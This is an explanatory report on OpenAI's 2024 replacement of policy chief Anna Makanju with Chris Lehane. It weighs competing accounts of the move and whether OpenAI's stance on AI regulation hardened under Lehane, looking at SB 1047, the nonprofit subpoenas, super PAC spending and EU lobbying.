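# OpenAI's 2024 change of policy chief: from Anna Makanju to Chris Lehane

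## What happened in August 2024

On 30 August 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told its employees that Chris Lehane would be its head of global policy. Lehane, a political strategist, had joined the company earlier that year. Anna Makanju, who had led its dealings with governments since 2021, moved to a new post as vice president of global impact.

The New York Times reported the appointment that day, a Friday, and other outlets worked from its report. Tanna's short Reuters item, *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports*, gave Lehane's title as vice president of global policy and noted that OpenAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment. A longer New York Times article from the following days, *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up*, repeated that the company had told staff about the appointment that Friday.

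The evidence is weaker for Makanju's part in the change than for Lehane's. It comes mainly from Agarwal (2024), *OpenAI Appoints Political Veteran Chris Lehane as Head of Global Policy*, published on the technology site TechStory on 31 August. Agarwal attributes the company's explanation, that it was restructuring the global affairs team for a new phase of growth, to an OpenAI spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, but names no source for Makanju's new duties. Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*, an alumni profile from after the move, confirms her new title of vice president of global impact.

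### What a global affairs department does

Global affairs is OpenAI's department for dealing with governments, lawmakers and the public on policy. An AI company has reason to keep one because legislators can decide what tests a model must pass before release, or who pays when it causes harm, and public bodies are also potential customers. Lehane similarly said in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) that the companies need light regulation and contracts, and that the government needs AI systems.

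The daily work is lobbying in a broad sense. OpenAI's *State Government Affairs Lead (Northeast Region)*, an advertisement for a job covering New York, Pennsylvania and nearby states, illustrates it. The person hired gets to know elected officials and agency heads, works on policy documents, prepares OpenAI's leaders for meetings with government and represents the company in public and in private. The team also advises colleagues on the risks and opportunities in new state and local policy. The head of such a department can expect a large say in what the company asks lawmakers for.

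### Makanju's career and her work after ChatGPT

Makanju came to the job from law and foreign policy. After graduating from Stanford Law School in 2004, she clerked at the International Criminal Court, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and a US appeals court, then joined the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. She spent five months as an organiser on Barack Obama's first presidential campaign and then eight years in his administration, according to the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju*. She started at the Pentagon, working on policy towards the former Yugoslav states, and rose to chief of staff for European and NATO policy. Later she was Russia director at the National Security Council, an adviser at the US mission to the United Nations, and a special adviser to Vice President Joe Biden, for whom she worked on the war in Ukraine and the Cyprus peace process. Her role as Biden's adviser covered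 51 countries, according to Coty, the cosmetics company whose board she joined in December 2020.

She left government with the change of administration in 2017. At SpaceX she worked on expanding access to Starlink, its satellite internet service. In 2018 she moved to Facebook, where she dealt with election interference and with the rules that governments were starting to write for online content. OpenAI hired her three years later as head of public policy, according to Stanford Law School, and made her vice president of global affairs afterwards. (Agarwal has her holding the vice presidency for three years, which seems to run the two titles together.)

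After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians suddenly wanted to know what it was. In *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile of Lehane for the AI publication Transformer, Lapowsky credits Makanju with leading the educational road show and "charm offensive" that followed. Lapowsky also quotes an unnamed former Obama administration official, who said Makanju was trying to get OpenAI an audience and have people see it as "a constructive player".

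Much of this meant putting Sam Altman, the chief executive, in front of the people who would write the rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"*, an interview from April 2024, says Makanju guided Altman through a successful first round of Washington appearances in 2023. That May, with Makanju seated behind him, Altman testified at a Senate hearing and proposed that the government license companies developing large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He also met national leaders abroad that spring and early summer, including Emmanuel Macron of France, Rishi Sunak of Britain and Narendra Modi of India.

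### Lehane's career before OpenAI

Lehane's background is in campaigns and crisis work. He was a lawyer and spokesman in Bill Clinton's White House, where he and a colleague, Mark Fabiani, coordinated the response to Whitewater, the long-running scandal over a property investment by the Clintons. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, describes how they released documents to the press rather than withholding them, in such volume that reporters would struggle to reduce them to one damaging story. The two men earned the nickname "Masters of Disaster", which Lehane later put on the cover of a book about damage control.

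He then worked on Al Gore's 2000 presidential campaign. Axios lists him as press secretary, while the Revolving Door Project lists him as deputy campaign manager. From 2001 he and Fabiani ran a consultancy for clients with public image problems, including the cyclist Lance Armstrong.

Airbnb hired Lehane in 2015, when cities were trying to restrict short-term rentals. He responded by treating the platform's users as a political constituency. In San Francisco, he organised hosts and customers against Proposition F, a ballot measure to limit these rentals, which voters rejected.

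From 2022 he did similar work for cryptocurrency. He became chief strategy officer of Haun Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in the sector, and in 2023 joined an advisory council at Coinbase, a large crypto exchange. Lapowsky credits him with setting up Fairshake, the industry's super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). Fairshake did little to explain crypto. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) quotes a former Coinbase employee who told the journalist Charles Duhigg that the point was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive", meaning their re-election.

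Of OpenAI's two policy executives, Makanju had spent most of her career inside governments and international courts, while Lehane had spent most of his trying to win public fights for clients.

### From consultant to vice president

In *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election*, Lehane told Albergotti (2024) how he came to join OpenAI. He had got to know Altman a little when Altman was at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Airbnb came out of, and had gone there a couple of times to talk to founders about policy and communications. After ChatGPT's release, he contacted Altman with some advice and told him that OpenAI would be like a long-shot presidential candidate who wins the nomination, famous overnight but not well known. Those exchanges eventually led to talks about a job.

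Axios reported in April 2024 that Lehane had been consulting for OpenAI for around a year, so he started in about the spring of 2023, when Makanju was taking Altman round Washington. For roughly a year, she was OpenAI's policy chief while he was an outside adviser.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then reinstated him five days later. According to Axios, Lehane was with Altman during those days and helped him engineer his return. Lapowsky also reports that he was there, as a consultant. Lapowsky dates his arrival on OpenAI's staff to early 2024, as vice president of public works. Fintool's *Chris Lehane*, a profile on an investor-data site, dates his move from Haun Ventures to OpenAI to April. The Revolving Door Project gives August 2024 as his official start, but that was when he was promoted; he had given Axios an interview as an OpenAI vice president four months earlier.

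That interview is the best record of how the company first divided the work. Makanju, as vice president of global affairs, led the effort to engage policymakers. Lehane said he would work with "the next circle of stakeholders" on questions such as how AI affects classrooms, health care and science. He compared the task to his work at Airbnb, where he had to explain an American platform to the places it was changing. His theme was AI as "critical infrastructure", with the New Deal as the precedent, which presumably explains the unusual phrase "public works" in his title.

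Makanju did not suggest in her remarks to Axios that month that she and Lehane were competing. She said there was "much more work than there are people to do it", and described OpenAI after the November crisis as "very tightly collaborative". She also asked how, if 92 per cent of Fortune 500 companies were using OpenAI's tools, every charity and public agency that serves poorer communities could use them too. By September, her job was largely to address that question.

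### Who held which job after 30 August

The August announcement changed the April division of work between Lehane and Makanju. Lehane took over policy, which Makanju had led. Makanju took charge of making OpenAI's technology accessible to people around the world, which overlaps a good deal with the work Lehane had defined as his own in the spring.

According to Agarwal, Makanju would continue to work closely with Lehane on policy and remain a key liaison between OpenAI and governments. Agarwal does not say which governments or decisions stayed with her, so it is hard to judge how much of her old job she kept. OpenAI presented the move as part of a restructuring, while a former employee later told Lapowsky that it was involuntary.

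Lehane was already senior at OpenAI before the promotion. When Coinbase appointed him to its board in July 2024, a Reuters story in The Hindu described him as a member of OpenAI's executive team. In August he took charge of policy while remaining a Coinbase director.

Lehane had run both policy and communications at Airbnb, but OpenAI did not put him in charge of communications. On 22 August, eight days before the policy announcement, the company made Hannah Wong its first chief communications officer. Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024) lists media relations, internal communications, strategic messaging, events and social media among her responsibilities. Wong had joined from Apple in 2021. Her team grew from eight members when ChatGPT launched to more than 50 by the time of her appointment.

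OpenAI made both appointments during a summer of executive hiring. It had recently hired a chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and a chief product officer, Kevin Weil, and had added seven people to its board. It had more than 1,700 employees, according to The New York Times, and 80 per cent of them had started after ChatGPT's release. It was also in talks with investors about a deal that would value it at $100 billion, and was considering changing its existing structure, in which a nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation.

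Axios noted that Wong continued to report to Altman. Lehane's and Makanju's reporting lines are not public. Lehane's seat on the executive team suggests that he had regular contact with Altman, but it does not show whom he reported to. Whether Makanju now reported to Lehane matters a good deal in judging whether she had lost rank or only moved to a different subject area.

### The confusion over titles

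Press reports gave Lehane and Makanju more titles than they had jobs. In late August 2024, Reuters called Lehane vice president of global policy, while The New York Times called him head of global policy. On 8 October, Axios called him "V.P. for global affairs", which was nearly Makanju's old title, but Albergotti was still calling him head of global policy at the end of the month. By March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* and Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World* both called him chief global affairs officer. He probably received that title between October and March, and it is unclear whether it brought any new powers.

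Some publications continued to use Lehane's old titles. A chart of Coinbase's leadership in The Information, which cites staff numbers from the end of March 2025, lists him as OpenAI's vice president of public works, a job he had left in August 2024. On 13 May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* called him vice president of global affairs, while Axios called him chief global affairs officer.

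In January 2026, Ann O'Leary, who works under Lehane, became vice president of global policy, the title he had received in August 2024. Her former law firm, Jenner & Block, announced the appointment in *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026). In an article from the autumn of 2024, "OpenAI's vice president of global policy" therefore means Lehane, and in one from 2026 it should mean O'Leary.

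Two undated profiles, the Aspen Security Forum's *Anna Makanju* and Fintool's *Anna Makanju*, also still list Makanju under her old title, vice president of global affairs. Such pages often go years without an update, so they are poor evidence that she kept the post after August 2024.

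## Why Makanju was replaced: two accounts

OpenAI attributed the change to growth. A former employee later said that Makanju lost the policy job against her will. Neither explanation is well documented, because both are available only as paraphrases. The first is a paraphrase of a spokeswoman's statement, and the second is a journalist's paraphrase of the unnamed former employee.

### The case that OpenAI was reorganising for growth

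Liz Bourgeois gave the company's explanation. She spoke for the department concerned, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) had reported in March that she would lead OpenAI's policy communications. Agarwal paraphrases her as saying that OpenAI was restructuring the global affairs team to increase the impact of various departments as it entered a new phase of growth. This is so vague that it could describe almost any reorganisation, and it does not mention Makanju's performance or wishes.

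OpenAI did grow quickly. Four in five of the employees whom The New York Times counted had joined since ChatGPT's release. Lehane told Albergotti that October that the company had gone from about 700 people to almost 2,000 in a year. Makanju's global affairs department had grown even faster. It had three people at the start of 2023 and 35 by June 2024, with plans for 50 by the end of the year, according to figures that OpenAI gave the Financial Times that June and that Computing relayed in *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*. David Robinson, the head of policy planning, recalled that in the early days senior people would want a conversation and "there was nobody who could pick up the phone".

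OpenAI's federal lobbying spending also rose 30 per cent, to $340,000 in the first quarter of 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024). Meta spent $7.6 million in the same quarter, so OpenAI had reason to expect its own lobbying to expand much further.

A department that grows more than tenfold in eighteen months usually needs more than one senior manager. Axios reported in April that OpenAI acknowledged needing more senior figures, besides Altman, to deal with decision-makers and communities around the world. Makanju similarly said there was more work than people to do it, and called the company "really small" compared with Google. She was also interested in getting OpenAI's tools to charities and public agencies months before she took the new post, so she quite possibly wanted it.

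The year's other appointments fit this account. Sarah Friar and Kevin Weil came from senior jobs at established technology companies. So did two less prominent recruits named in The New York Times: Ben Nimmo, who had led Facebook's work against deceptive political campaigns, and Joaquin Candela, who had worked there on reducing the risks of AI. OpenAI was filling its upper ranks with people who had already done similar work at bigger companies, including Lehane, who had run policy at Airbnb.

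Growth is a weaker explanation for this particular swap. By April OpenAI already had two vice presidents with separate areas. In August it added nobody, but moved policy from the vice president who had built the policy team to the newer one. A shortage of managers does not explain that move. OpenAI might have made it because it thought the newer vice president better suited the next phase.

### The case that she was pushed aside

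The claim that Makanju was demoted comes from Lapowsky's 2026 investigation for Transformer. A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI had moved Makanju involuntarily to a less prominent role. Lapowsky interviewed 18 people for the article, including former OpenAI staff, former colleagues of Lehane and lawmakers, but attributes this claim to only one of them, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation.

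Anyone working at OpenAI could form a view on whether Makanju's new role was less prominent, but only Makanju, the people who made the decision, or someone they had confided in would know whether she had agreed to it. Lapowsky does not explain how the former employee knew.

The former employee also disliked the direction of the policy team. Someone who appears to be the same person recalled wondering why OpenAI employed Lehane, and compared the team's conduct over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, to a bulldog's. Someone with those opinions is more likely to see a reshuffle as a purge. But such a person may also have talked to colleagues who were unhappy about it, so the hostility is a reason to treat the account with caution but not to dismiss it.

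OpenAI declined to comment on personnel. It disputed other points in the same article, including the suggestion that Lehane was involved in its legal strategy in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, so it might also have denied the claim about Makanju if it had thought this worthwhile. But Bourgeois also declined to discuss individual departures. That looks like ordinary company practice, which makes the refusal very weak evidence either way.

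Lapowsky discloses that Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has received money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute has also funded Encode, a small AI safety group that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring and received a subpoena from the company. The institute itself has in the past taken money from Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. The only published source for the demotion is therefore an outlet with financial ties to one of OpenAI's opponents, though none of this shows that a funder influenced the article, which quotes several admirers of Lehane at length.

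Circumstantial evidence gives the claim some support. Lehane had helped Altman through the crisis of November 2023, and The New York Times reports that Altman and other leaders led the recruitment of executives that followed. After surviving the revolt, Altman might well have wanted the person who helped him to run the company's political work. Still, Makanju had also worked closely with Altman that year, and neither Axios nor Lapowsky reports that she sided with the board. Lehane's closeness to Altman is better evidence that Altman supported him than that Altman had stopped supporting Makanju.

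OpenAI was also facing more hostile attention. Departing employees had objected to exit agreements that would take away their shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then dropped the practice. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman, citing a June 2024 New York Times article in which OpenAI insiders warned of a "reckless" race for dominance. Lapowsky writes that promoting a crisis specialist at such a time "hardly seemed coincidental". That is a reasonable inference about why OpenAI wanted Lehane, but it doesn't establish whether Makanju minded.

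### What would tell the accounts apart

In August 2024, Makanju and Lehane both had the title of vice president. OpenAI has not published its reporting lines, which would normally show whether Makanju had been demoted.

Lehane and Makanju were equals at first, but he clearly became the more powerful of the two. Axios (2025) was calling him chief global affairs officer by March 2025, while Makanju was still a vice president when she left the company in 2026. *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he took over the communications team in January 2026 after Hannah Wong left. He kept it until OpenAI recruited Jill Hazelbaker from Uber to start in early December. His rise is weak evidence of what anyone intended in August 2024, since he may have earned the later promotions.

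Nobody has reported how many of the global affairs staff went with Makanju, or what budget she had. Two small pieces of evidence suggest that work with charities stayed at least partly in Lehane's department. An undated profile on data.org, *Alex Nawar*, lists the head of OpenAI Academy, which teaches people to use AI, as a member of the global affairs team, where he had earlier led nonprofit partnerships. And when OpenAI announced its Nonprofit Jam in 2025, which gave participants a year's free access to ChatGPT Plus, Lehane supplied a statement on why charities needed the technology, which one might have expected from the vice president of global impact. Makanju's team may have sat inside global affairs, in which case she probably did report to Lehane, but this evidence is not enough to establish it.

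Another good way to test the two accounts would be to compare Makanju's and Lehane's places on the executive team. Tanna reported that Lehane had a seat, but it is not public whether Makanju had one before or after the change. If she had a seat and lost it, the former employee's account would look much stronger.

Makanju told Stanford Law School, in the alumni profile that appeared while she held the global impact job, that she had "always" done what seemed "interesting and valuable and hopefully beneficial". The profile lists the new title as the next step in her career and does not explain why she changed jobs. One would expect this whether or not she had moved happily, because few executives would use an alumni magazine to complain about their current employer.

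### Makanju's work after the change

Describing the global impact job to Stanford, Makanju said she was thinking about "how to create an infrastructure that ensures a really broad benefit" from AI. She said good results would not happen unless people arranged for them. She expected AI to transform everyone's lives within a decade, probably sooner.

Makanju kept talking publicly about governments. In October 2025 she appeared on a podcast by the futurist Sinead Bovell, where she discussed world leaders' reactions to AI demonstrations, international cooperation and the risk of whole countries being left behind. The listing for the episode, *AI Is Moving Faster Than Governments Can Think* (Bovell, 2025), still gives her old title. The interview fits Agarwal's report that she would remain a liaison with governments, but it doesn't show that she was doing that work.

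In the spring of 2026, Makanju left OpenAI for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and makes grants. The foundation's chair, Taylor (2026), announced on 24 March in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that she would arrive in mid-April as Head of AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy, to help charities, philanthropic institutions and similar groups use AI to do more. Taylor also named Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, to lead work on AI's risks to society, and Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, to lead life sciences. The foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. By December it had become the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes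 The New York Times.

Her programme opened that summer with a $100 million grant to the Common Health Coalition, a group of health organisations, announced on 13 August according to the American Hospital Association. The grant funds Breakthroughs to Follow-Through, which aims first to at least double hepatitis C cure rates in eight states and localities within two years. Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation* reported that the work starts in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the partners planned to name the other four places within six months.

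Hepatitis C suits the purpose because doctors have had a highly effective cure for more than a decade, yet two thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, Makanju writes that AI tools could combine a patient's scattered records, find people who have dropped out of care and direct a clinic's limited staff to where they can do most good. If this works, the partners intend to extend it to HIV prevention and some curable cancers. The wider programme, which is too new to have results, has three priorities: using AI in essential services, giving charities the expertise to adopt it, and building tools that many organisations can share.

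This is recognisably the problem Makanju raised with Axios in April 2024. She also has a personal connection to health care. Her mother died of cancer at 42 after an insurer refused treatment because of a pre-existing condition, and Obama's promise to end such refusals drew her to his campaign. Someone with that background might well have preferred this work to more arguments over AI bills.

### Why the later job does not settle the question

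The 2024 move was probably not a first step towards the major foundation post that Makanju took about nineteen months later. The foundation gained access to its large resources only through OpenAI's recapitalisation in the autumn of 2025, so nobody could have offered her the job in anything like its present form in August 2024.

An executive who is demoted may also come to enjoy the new job, do it well and earn a better one, and the company may be glad to find a good place for a respected colleague it displaced. A minor job at the foundation would not have shown that OpenAI forced Makanju out of policy two years before, either.

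Both accounts can be true. Bourgeois explained why OpenAI reorganised the department, while the former employee described how Makanju came to change positions within it. OpenAI could have needed a larger policy operation, decided that Lehane should run it, and told Makanju so without giving her a choice. Bourgeois's statement would then be accurate but incomplete. The accounts would conflict only if OpenAI had said that Makanju asked for the move or agreed to it, and Agarwal's paraphrase contains no such claim.

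## Whether OpenAI's stance on regulation changed with its policy chief

OpenAI's critics say the company invited regulation while Makanju ran policy and began to fight it under Lehane. Lapowsky makes this argument most fully, writing that Lehane's time in charge "has aligned with a far more aggressive stance" towards anyone in OpenAI's way. Lapowsky also concedes that it is often hard to know what part, if any, Lehane played in a particular tactic.

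If Lehane caused the change, OpenAI's positions should have hardened after he took over policy on 30 August 2024, or at the earliest after he joined the staff that April. The comparison is slightly less clear because he was already helping Altman as a consultant during the crisis of November 2023.

### The methods critics expected

Much of the alarm about Lehane stems from Charles Duhigg's profile of him in The New Yorker in October 2024. Duhigg wrote that the crypto industry had attacked unfriendly candidates with "political savagery". One political operative told him, in much cruder words, that the industry would destroy anyone even slightly critical of it. According to Lapowsky, the profile stunned OpenAI employees who had not known Lehane's history. Duhigg also wrote, in a passage that Axios quotes, that technology companies would keep using their money and "giant user base" as "a lure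 and a weapon".

In a talk at Amherst College, which Lapowsky quotes, Lehane said that people under attack should make public who is behind the criticism and how they hope to benefit, so that the critics pay "some type of price". He agreed when his interviewer suggested that this meant fighting back and making it hurt.

Critics therefore had reason to expect election spending, appeals to users and pressure on opponents. They can cite a super PAC as evidence of the spending and a set of subpoenas as evidence of the pressure, but Lapowsky describes no campaign among ChatGPT's users like the one Lehane ran among Airbnb's hosts.

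### Altman's retreat from licensing

The critics' best documented evidence is that Altman changed his mind about licences. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level. He also wanted developers to test such models before release, with outside help, and to publish the results. At the hearing itself, he called a new licensing agency his "number one" recommendation, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*.

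Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 and said that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Fortune (2025) quotes him asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". This reversed his earlier position, which is also on record in his own words.

The two hearings were two years apart, however, and Altman's views in between do not show a sudden change when Lehane was promoted. In May 2024, about two weeks after Lehane joined the staff, Altman said on the *All-In* podcast that an international agency should oversee the most powerful systems, much as regulators oversee aircraft. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says the AI revolution should face regulations* reports these remarks. Recall's *In conversation with Sam Altman*, an automated summary and so a weaker source, adds that he already had doubts about California's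 proposed rules, which he thought were complex and unclear about what counted as AI.

Lehane was still praising the 2023 testimony two months after he took over policy. He told Albergotti in October 2024 that Altman had been the first major figure in the industry to call for appropriate regulation, and that this had shown his character. "Appropriate" can describe almost any rule, and in the same interview Lehane cited the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a model. He said politicians of both parties had given up on regulating the web like television and had aimed to make America the centre of a new industry. Lehane was therefore leaning towards light rules before Donald Trump won the election, but he was not yet disowning Altman's earlier position.

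In March 2025, Lehane explained the new message to Axios, saying that companies like OpenAI had "gotten pretty comfortable" with releasing AI responsibly and that the biggest risk might now be missing the opportunity.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety and security protocols against catastrophic harms, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and given California's attorney general a role in enforcement. OpenAI opposed the bill, but when Lapowsky asked about this, the company replied that it had done so before Lehane officially took on the policy role.

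The dates support this. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August, nine days before the company announced Lehane's promotion. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the letter. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported on it the next day, which confirms the timing.

But the word "officially" matters, because Lehane had been an OpenAI executive for almost four months by then. Bloomberg Law reported on 26 April that he had joined that week. He could have influenced the decision from his other post, although nobody has produced evidence that he did. The dispute over the bill also continued after the letter. In early September, with Lehane now in charge of policy, OpenAI employees who supported the bill were still signing an open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, a friend of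 Lehane's. Kwon had told staff that they could sign if they wanted to. OpenAI reportedly put plans to expand its San Francisco offices on hold while it pressed Newsom for a veto, and declined to discuss this with Lapowsky. The company's reply is good evidence about who was in charge when OpenAI chose to oppose the bill, but it does not cover the last stage of the dispute.

The letter also counts against the view that Makanju made OpenAI friendlier to regulation, because she was still policy chief when Kwon sent it. That June, she had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was not trying to "quash regulations", according to Computing.

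Kwon said OpenAI supported the bill's focus on safety but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, the most advanced ones, because the risks concerned national security and state agencies lacked the expertise. He might have argued that this was consistent with Altman's licensing proposal, which was also federal. But Kwon did not ask for licences. He said OpenAI supported three bills in Congress, which would back the new US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and fund AI education. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision" of his bill. That is a little unfair, since Kwon objected to states enforcing safety protocols, but he did not say what a better protocol would contain. OpenAI had already moved some way from the 2023 testimony while Makanju was policy chief.

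### The subpoenas to nonprofits

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Several nonprofits objected, and Encode, an AI safety group, filed a brief against the plan in a lawsuit Elon Musk had already brought. OpenAI then served the leaders of several of these groups with subpoenas demanding documents. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel.

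OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was backing its opponents. Calvin denied that Musk was funding Encode. The subpoena also covered communications with Musk about SB 53, a later California safety bill that Encode supported. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate supporters of a law it would have to obey. Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation", and OpenAI told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Lehane, oversees evidence gathering.

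Lehane's only connection to the subpoenas is that the tactic resembles his advice at Amherst about exposing who is behind one's critics. Lawyers in a bitter commercial dispute don't need a political strategist's advice to look for a rival's money. Kwon, who held a senior post under both policy chiefs, is the executive on record defending the subpoenas. He also signed the earlier letter on SB 1047.

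The restructuring explains much of OpenAI's behavior. It gave the company new opponents and put a very large sum of money at stake, and would have done so even if Makanju had still been in charge. It explains OpenAI's interest in SB 53 less well, which makes that interest the most useful detail in Calvin's complaint.

### Leading the Future

Lehane is more closely linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025. Its first backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its backing totaled $100 million. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the PAC would support AI-friendly candidates from both parties and follow the approach of David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and crypto.

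Lapowsky writes that the group's founders drew on Lehane's input and modeled it on Fairshake, the crypto super PAC he had set up. The Information, which Lapowsky cites, reports that Lehane advises the group informally. The group launched a year after he took over policy, so the Revolving Door Project cannot be right to call setting it up one of his "first acts" at OpenAI.

Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill. The group ran advertisements attacking him over his past work for the software company Palantir, although a Palantir co-founder was among its donors. Bores thought the group had announced its campaign so early, more than a year before the election, to frighten other legislators. Duhigg had described a very similar tactic in crypto.

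In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC or candidate. It says that Brockman and his wife Anna support Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations". OpenAI also told Lapowsky that Brockman's $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, was personal. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had not given Leading the Future "funding or any other support".

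There is no evidence against this as far as the money is concerned, but Lehane's advice is harder to separate from the company. The June 2026 statement allows employees to advise political organisations in their own time, which would cover him, though it names only the Brockmans. Lehane's job is to decide what OpenAI wants from lawmakers, and he cannot really set that aside when he advises a group that is trying to elect friendlier lawmakers.

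Other AI companies have also begun spending on elections without employing Lehane. Super PACs backed by Meta and Google had put $10.7 million into ten California legislative races by May 2026, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. Theodore Schleifer of The New York Times, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*, describes a "proxy war" between Leading the Future and Public First, a group allied with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. So OpenAI's president might have funded a super PAC even without Lehane. But Fairshake's success probably encouraged all of this spending, and Lehane is partly responsible for that.

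### Lobbying in Europe under Makanju

The critics' account also depends on how cooperative OpenAI was before Lehane. The strongest contrary evidence on this point is *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time investigation based on documents the European Commission released under freedom of information rules.

The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which puts heavier duties on "high risk" systems, including human oversight and records that let officials trace how a system works. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels and said they were worried that the law would treat general purpose systems as high risk. That September the company argued in a seven-page paper sent to officials that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system in itself. It opposed an amendment that would have classed AI-generated text and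 images as high risk if people might mistake them for human work. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions.

OpenAI got much of what it sought. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave providers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

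Makanju led public policy throughout, but Perrigo attributes the lobbying to the company rather than to her. The same month Altman asked the Senate to require licences, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

The European documents undermine the claim that OpenAI welcomed regulation until Lehane arrived, because they show that it was already inviting regulation in general while resisting particular rules that would bind it. But asking for narrower definitions in a policy paper is much milder than a super PAC's attempt to end a legislator's career, so the documents do little to weaken the claim that OpenAI has treated its opponents more roughly since he arrived.

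The Revolving Door Project says that OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from just under $1.8 million in 2024 to nearly $3 million in 2025, and was $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026. Spending was already rising under Makanju, and the totals do not show what the lobbyists asked for, so they also do not show whether OpenAI's stance on regulation changed.

### Trump's election

Trump's victory in November 2024 is the most obvious alternative explanation for OpenAI's softer line on federal rules. He rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI and asked for a new national strategy. In March 2025, Axios described the same change across the top AI companies, which had moved from "begging for regulation" and warning of dangers to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China.

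OpenAI's requests that month fitted the new government's priorities. It wanted federal law to override state AI laws, a balanced approach to export controls, freedom to train models on copyrighted material, investment in infrastructure, and more government use of AI. Lehane proposed voluntary review of companies' models by the US AI Safety Institute in place of compulsory licences. In return, the government would give participating companies "liability protections including preemption from state" rules, he told Insurance Journal (2025).

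Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that at the May 2025 hearing, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave joined Altman in urging a hands-off approach. When several companies change their message at about the same time, after the same election, a new policy chief at one of them is unlikely to be the main cause.

The election cannot explain everything, because Kwon's letter and Lehane's remarks about the Telecommunications Act came before it. Anthropic's ties to a rival super PAC also suggest that the election did not push every company equally far. OpenAI's leaders had some choice about how to respond to Trump, and Lehane presented the choice they made. But Lehane worked for Altman, whose own views had changed. No published account shows whether Lehane persuaded Altman or carried out what Altman wanted.

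### Reverse federalism and the 2026 coalition

OpenAI's position changed again while Lehane was still in charge. By the spring of 2026, Congress had failed to override state AI laws, and Lehane turned to what he calls "reverse federalism". Under this approach, a few large states pass similar laws that together work as a national standard until Congress passes one. California was first, with SB 53. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble it, and Illinois was next.

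Explaining the approach, Lehane told Politico that these states were always going to regulate AI and the only question was "what kind" of rules they would choose. The California and New York laws require disclosure and reporting but add little legal liability, and Calvin says OpenAI worked to weaken both. On this evidence, the critics could fairly call reverse federalism a more effective way to limit regulation.

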